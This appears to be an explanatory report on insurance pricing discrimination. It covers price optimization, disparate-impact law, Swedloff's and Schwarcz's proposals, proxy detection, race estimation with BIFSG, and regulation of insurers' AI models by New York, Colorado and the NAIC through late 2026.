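Insurers do not always price by risk. Swedloff imagines two drivers who are equally likely to have an accident and have been with the same insurer for ten years. Driver A has never complained about the price, while Driver B shops around and has threatened to leave, so the insurer charges B less. National Public Radio reported that such differences could reach 30%, so A might pay $1,300 when B pays $1,000. The extra $300 does not reflect A's risk, so the practice breaches actuarial fairness, and consumer advocates argue that it also breaks ordinary rate laws. Insurers compare it to older discounts, such as low rates for teenage drivers that keep their parents as customers. They also say that competition protects consumers, although only 9% of homeowners in a Consumer Reports survey had changed insurer in the preceding three years. By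 May 2016, 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued notices limiting or banning the practice. Swedloff tentatively sees a case for bans, since insurers can now tailor prices to each customer's willingness to pay.

### Disparate-impact claims in late 2026

US law clearly supports disparate-impact claims in only a small part of the insurance market. The typical state ban does not cover them, and Swedloff wrote in the 2014 article that no rule prohibited disparate impacts in life or auto insurance prices. The main federal exception is housing. In 2013, HUD issued a rule under the Fair Housing Act that a practice can be unlawful because of its discriminatory effect, whatever the motive. HUD interpreted the rule to cover the sale of homeowners insurance.

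Swedloff overstated the rule when he wrote in 2014 that it presumably prohibited higher property insurance rates for people of color even if the rates were actuarially fair. HUD (2026) describes the rule in a January notice as allowing a practice with a discriminatory effect if it has a legally sufficient justification. An insurer could try to defend a price based on crime rates on that ground.

The Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. HUD revised its 2013 disparate-impact rule in September 2020, three months after Swedloff's second article appeared. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the revision before it took effect, and HUD reinstated the 2013 version in 2023.

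In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their disparate-impact rules, aiming to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. In January 2026, HUD proposed removing its rule entirely and leaving the matter to the courts. In August, it also proposed removing similar provisions from its rules for funding recipients, and reopened public comments for 60 days. HUD does not seem to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the rule Swedloff cited is probably still in force.

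Removing HUD's rule would not overturn the 2015 decision. A homeowner could still bring a claim under the Act, but courts would have to work out the burdens of proof and how the Act applies to insurance without the rule. Courts already do not have to defer to HUD's interpretation, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024.

Some states have said they will keep enforcing existing law. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, or NFHA (2026), fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. A driver challenging the disparate impact of auto premiums would still need a state law that covers them, because the federal housing rule does not extend to auto insurance.

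## Why disclosure falls short and what regulators could measure instead

In January 2019, New York's Department of Financial Services sent life insurers a guidance letter about pricing with outside data and algorithms. The department had just investigated the industry and, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), found insurers using data on credit, education, homeownership, court records and local rates of smoking and addiction. The letter requires insurers to keep race, national origin, status as a victim of domestic violence and other protected traits out of their pricing, and to explain why some customers pay more than others. Another law firm, Locke Lord (2019), adds that an insurer should not use outside data or models unless it can establish for itself that they comply.

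Swedloff calls the letter "a bit of a puzzle" because, on its face, it only tells insurers to obey existing law and be open about it. He objects that a regulator who reads a model's inputs will not spot a proxy made of many variables, and that any explanation an insurer builds from thousands of variables is an after-the-fact rationale.

An insurer can be transparent by disclosing the inputs to its model, explaining one customer's price, or publishing what each protected group pays. Swedloff doubts that disclosing inputs or explaining individual prices will protect vulnerable groups, and he asks for prices by group.

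### What a list of inputs reveals

In the ProMarket essay, Swedloff concedes that people can work out which characteristics a model uses, but argues that knowing them may not help. In the earlier example, an insurer has data on 25 shopping habits, each found in 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Someone who guessed a customer's group from a single habit would be right 60% of the time, so no habit on the list looks like much of a proxy, but using all 25 would raise that to about 85%.

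A regulator who had the customers' data and knew which group each one belonged to could discover this. She could train a second model to predict group membership from the 25 habits and check how often it was right. Swedloff's worry that such combinations could be "impenetrable" is therefore justified only for someone who has the list but no data on the groups. This strengthens his case for collecting that data.

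Disclosing inputs could also help customers, whether or not they belong to a protected group, avoid mistakes on their applications. An insurer can sometimes refuse a claim because the application contained a material misstatement, roughly one that substantially changed the price. Swedloff imagines a homeowner who applies as Bud, although his legal name is Bernard, to an insurer whose model associates the name Bernard with more losses. Bud has no reason to think that his first name matters, yet the insurer could argue that he misstated his risk. Swedloff wants courts to adjust the standard for what counts as material. Telling applicants which answers affect the price would also help.

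### Explaining one customer's price

Insurers can use existing methods to explain their prices. One common method, Shapley values, divides the full difference between a customer's price and the average price among the model's inputs. The analyst adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much each one changes the predicted loss, and averages the changes for each input.

Suppose a customer has 15 of the 25 habits, the average for the costlier group. Under the best model, she has an 88% chance of belonging to that group and pays about $1,153, compared with an average price of $1,000. A Shapley explanation would list the 15 habits that raised her price and the 10 missing habits that lowered it, for a net increase of $153. This would accurately describe the model's arithmetic, which partly answers Swedloff's complaint about made-up explanations. But the customer would not learn that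 the habits correlate with group membership, or why any of them predicts losses.

The method also cannot show whether a habit is a proxy or a cause. In the earlier examples, the shopping habit only tracked group membership, while late-night driving caused accidents. A customer with either habit paid $1,120, and in both cases the explanation would be that the habit added $120.

Shapley values are more useful for studying a gap between groups. They would attribute about $9 of the $223 gap to each of the 25 habits, so a regulator would know that banning the use of any single habit would achieve little. The regulator would again need to know who belongs to which group.

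### Twitter followers and causal stories

Swedloff illustrates his distrust of explanations with an imagined correlation between death rates and Twitter follower counts. He suggests that people who tweet more might gain followers but exercise less, and so die earlier. He admits he made up this story to fit the correlation, and asks whether being able to tell it makes a price based on the correlation any fairer. He leaves the question open, although he also says it seems fair to ban pricing on correlations that have no obvious causal story.

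This is in tension with his own test for disparate impact, which includes the causal story as one of three considerations. If he can invent a causal story for Twitter followers in a sentence, an insurer can do the same for any variable that burdens a protected group.

Swedloff could reply that explaining why a group has higher losses is different from explaining how a model works. In his life insurance example, the causal story is about why older people are more likely to die soon, and nobody has to explain the model. A regulator could likewise ask why a group has higher losses without asking what each of a thousand inputs contributes. Swedloff does not draw this distinction, but it would make his position more consistent.

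The regulator would still need evidence to separate true explanations from invented ones. If lack of exercise explains the Twitter correlation, the number of followers should predict deaths much less well among people who exercise equally. An insurer that has confirmed this has a better case than one that offers only a plausible explanation.

Actuaries usually hold that a variable that reliably predicts losses can justify a price difference whether or not it causes them. When New York proposed in 2024 that insurers show an "intuitive, logical relationship" between their data and a customer's risk, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) suggested "rational explanation" as alternative wording. Neither phrase clearly rules out the Twitter story, because an explanation devised after the fact can still be logical.

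### Publishing prices by group

Swedloff wants regulators to let insurers gather data on race and prices, and then to make it public so that researchers can check whether vulnerable groups pay more in particular lines of insurance. He also says regulators need technical expertise and enough information to see what the algorithms are using. So he wants some disclosure of inputs, at least to regulators, and objects only to relying on it.

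The proposal is a few sentences long and leaves a lot out. Swedloff discusses enabling insurers to gather the data but not requiring them to, and an insurer that expects embarrassing results has little reason to volunteer. He also doesn't ask for claims data here, although it would make the price data much more informative.

In the shopping and late-night driving examples, the group that costs more to insure pays $1,072 on average and the other group pays $928, so a researcher who saw only prices could not tell the two examples apart. These prices equal the groups' expected losses in the driving example, but in the shopping example the expected losses are $1,200 and $800.

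Claims data would therefore distinguish the two cases. But the insurer that uses a proxy seems to be undercharging the group that the proxy burdens, so a researcher who took a low price relative to claims as proof of fair treatment would wrongly clear that insurer.

### Collecting or inferring race

Insurers could ask customers their race, but this would reverse a protection that many states adopted on purpose. New York banned insurers in 1964 from asking about race, color, creed or national origin on their forms, according to *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data by Insurers* (2024), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. The usual reason for such bans is that an insurer that doesn't know a customer's race cannot deliberately use it. An insurer could keep the answers away from the people who set prices, but customers would have to trust it to do so.

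Swedloff does not discuss how measuring disparate impact could itself intrude on privacy, although privacy is one of his main concerns elsewhere in the article. He worries that insurers could use social media to infer a person's sexual orientation or HIV status. Measuring disparate impact on gay customers or people with HIV would require the same information.

The alternative is to estimate race. The best-known method in insurance regulation is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It uses a person's first name, surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Insurers can run it without asking customers anything.

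Estimating people's group membership can distort the measured gap in either direction. Suppose the true gap between two equally large groups is $144, and the analyst assigns 80% of each group correctly. If the errors are unrelated to price, the measured gap shrinks to about $86 because each assigned group includes some people from the other.

Now suppose that prices depend on where people live, and that the analyst also uses location to assign race. Everyone in one area pays $1,120 and everyone in the other pays $880. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live in the $1,120 area, the true gap is still $144 and the analyst still assigns the right race to 80% of people. But she measures a gap of $240, because she is comparing one area with the other. BIFSG also uses names, which should reduce this problem, but its use of addresses is a reason for caution when the insurer prices by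 location.

Names and addresses reveal even less about most other protected characteristics, such as disability or a history of domestic abuse. Debevoise infers that New York's current testing rules will in practice cover race and perhaps sex.

### Schwarcz's civil rights approach

Daniel Schwarcz made a much more detailed proposal in *Towards A Civil Rights Approach to Insurance Anti-Discrimination Law* (2020), published the same year as Swedloff's second article. He would require auto and homeowners insurers to publish data on individual transactions, including premiums, claims, zip codes, income and membership in protected groups. His model is the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, under which mortgage lenders have reported on individual applications since the 1970s. Researchers have used those reports in hundreds of studies of lending discrimination.

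Studies of insurance have had much less data to work with. The news organization ProPublica examined auto premiums by comparing quotes for hypothetical customers with industry-wide claims data, so critics could say that an insurer's own losses might justify its prices.

Schwarcz thinks the data would be fairly cheap to produce because insurers already report most of it to "statistical agents", organizations that pool claims data for the industry. But the agents do not record race, and they have refused to give regulators figures for individual insurers. After one such refusal, Texas stopped using the traditional system. A group of state regulators later worked out exactly what data they would need to study the effects of auto pricing on poor and minority customers, but the plan failed at the last minute.

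Insurers object that publication would expose trade secrets. Schwarcz replies that rivals could not reconstruct a pricing model, because the published data would leave out most of the inputs, such as credit information and driving history. He would also accept a delay of several years if regulators feared collusion. But without those inputs, researchers who found a gap between groups would often be unable to tell which variable produced it.

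The other half of the proposal would give customers a private right to sue. A customer would first have to show that a neutral practice disproportionately burdens a protected group. The insurer would then have to show a legitimate business reason, such as that the variable still predicts claims after controlling for protected characteristics. The insurer would still lose if it used the variable to exploit customers who don't shop around, if the variable was a proxy, or if an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative existed.

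Schwarcz would identify proxies with the kind of test the FTC ran on credit scores. The shopping habit would fail it. In the mixed driving example, most of the $394 surcharge would remain under the test, so the insurer would probably win, even though $154 of the surcharge reflects group membership.

Schwarcz would also repeal the bans on excessive and unfairly discriminatory rates in auto and homeowners insurance. He points to Illinois, which has had no such rate regulation since 1971 and generally has lower premiums than other states. He wants outsiders to do much of the enforcement because state regulators lack resources and have historically ignored the issue.

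Swedloff counts courts and legislatures among the regulators he addresses, but he does not propose letting customers sue over disparate impact. He relies on the agencies that Schwarcz distrusts and gives them more discretion. For example, an insurer that proved local crime rates predict theft claims equally well for every racial group would have a strong defense under Schwarcz's scheme, but a regulator could still reject the rate under Swedloff's because homeowners insurance is so important.

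### What regulators do now

In July 2024, New York issued a second letter that goes well beyond its 2019 one. It covers underwriting and pricing in all types of insurance and, according to Debevoise, deals with inputs, explanations and outcomes. Under it, insurers should check whether outside data acts as a proxy for a protected class and be able to explain how their models work. They must tell customers when they use AI or outside data, and customers can ask which data led to the decision.

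For outcomes, New York has set out three steps:

1. The insurer checks whether its data or model has disproportionate adverse effects on a protected class or on similar customers. If it finds none, it can stop.
2. If it finds some, it looks for a "legitimate, lawful and fair explanation", and changes the model if there isn't one.
3. If there is one, it searches for a less discriminatory alternative that still meets its business needs. It adopts any it finds, and otherwise repeats the search at least once a year.

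Insurers should run these tests before they start using a model and at least annually afterwards. The letter suggests several statistical measures, including Shapley values for finding the variables behind a disparity. These tests are close to the outcome test that Swedloff wanted, but insurers run them themselves and show the department their records on request, so the public does not see the results. Insurers also do not have to collect new data on race, and can limit the tests to classes they can identify from existing data or infer statistically. The letter is guidance on existing law and appears to remain in place in late 2026.

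Colorado's legislature went further in 2021 with a law that, according to JD Supra, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that "unfairly discriminate" by race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits. Unlike in ordinary rate law, the phrase here refers to protected groups. The state's insurance division then split the work into rules on how insurers supervise their models (governance) and rules on testing outcomes.

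The governance rules are in force. The division adopted them for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to auto and health insurers in August 2025. The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that these insurers had to comply fully by July 1, 2026, and that the rules cover data from devices that track driving.

Five years after the law passed, Colorado regulates how insurers supervise their models but has no standard for measuring what protected groups pay. The Colorado Division of Insurance published draft testing rules for life insurers in 2023, which covered only race and ethnicity, according to Troutman Pepper (2023). The draft would have required insurers to estimate race with BIFSG. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the division excused life insurers from describing their tests in their 2024 and 2025 annual reports but said it would expect the descriptions after that. It dropped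 that deadline in June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, auto and health insurers can now omit the descriptions until the division adopts testing rules.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has also concentrated on governance. Its December 2023 model bulletin on AI mainly concerns how insurers manage and document their AI systems, and it sets no limit on how much more a protected group may pay. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

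The NAIC has since developed a tool that helps state examiners question insurers about their AI. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes a 12-state trial that began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. The NAIC renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement during the trial. Rodriguez writes in *NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot* (2026) that the tool is meant to give regulators clearer insight into insurers' governance. That insight could cover insurers' choice of inputs, but it is not a test of outcomes.

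States do not have to use the tool. Mondaq reports that the NAIC could consider it for wider adoption at its fall 2026 meeting, and that states plan to keep insurers' answers confidential under their powers to examine companies. The outside researchers whom Swedloff wanted to check insurers' prices would therefore not see those answers.
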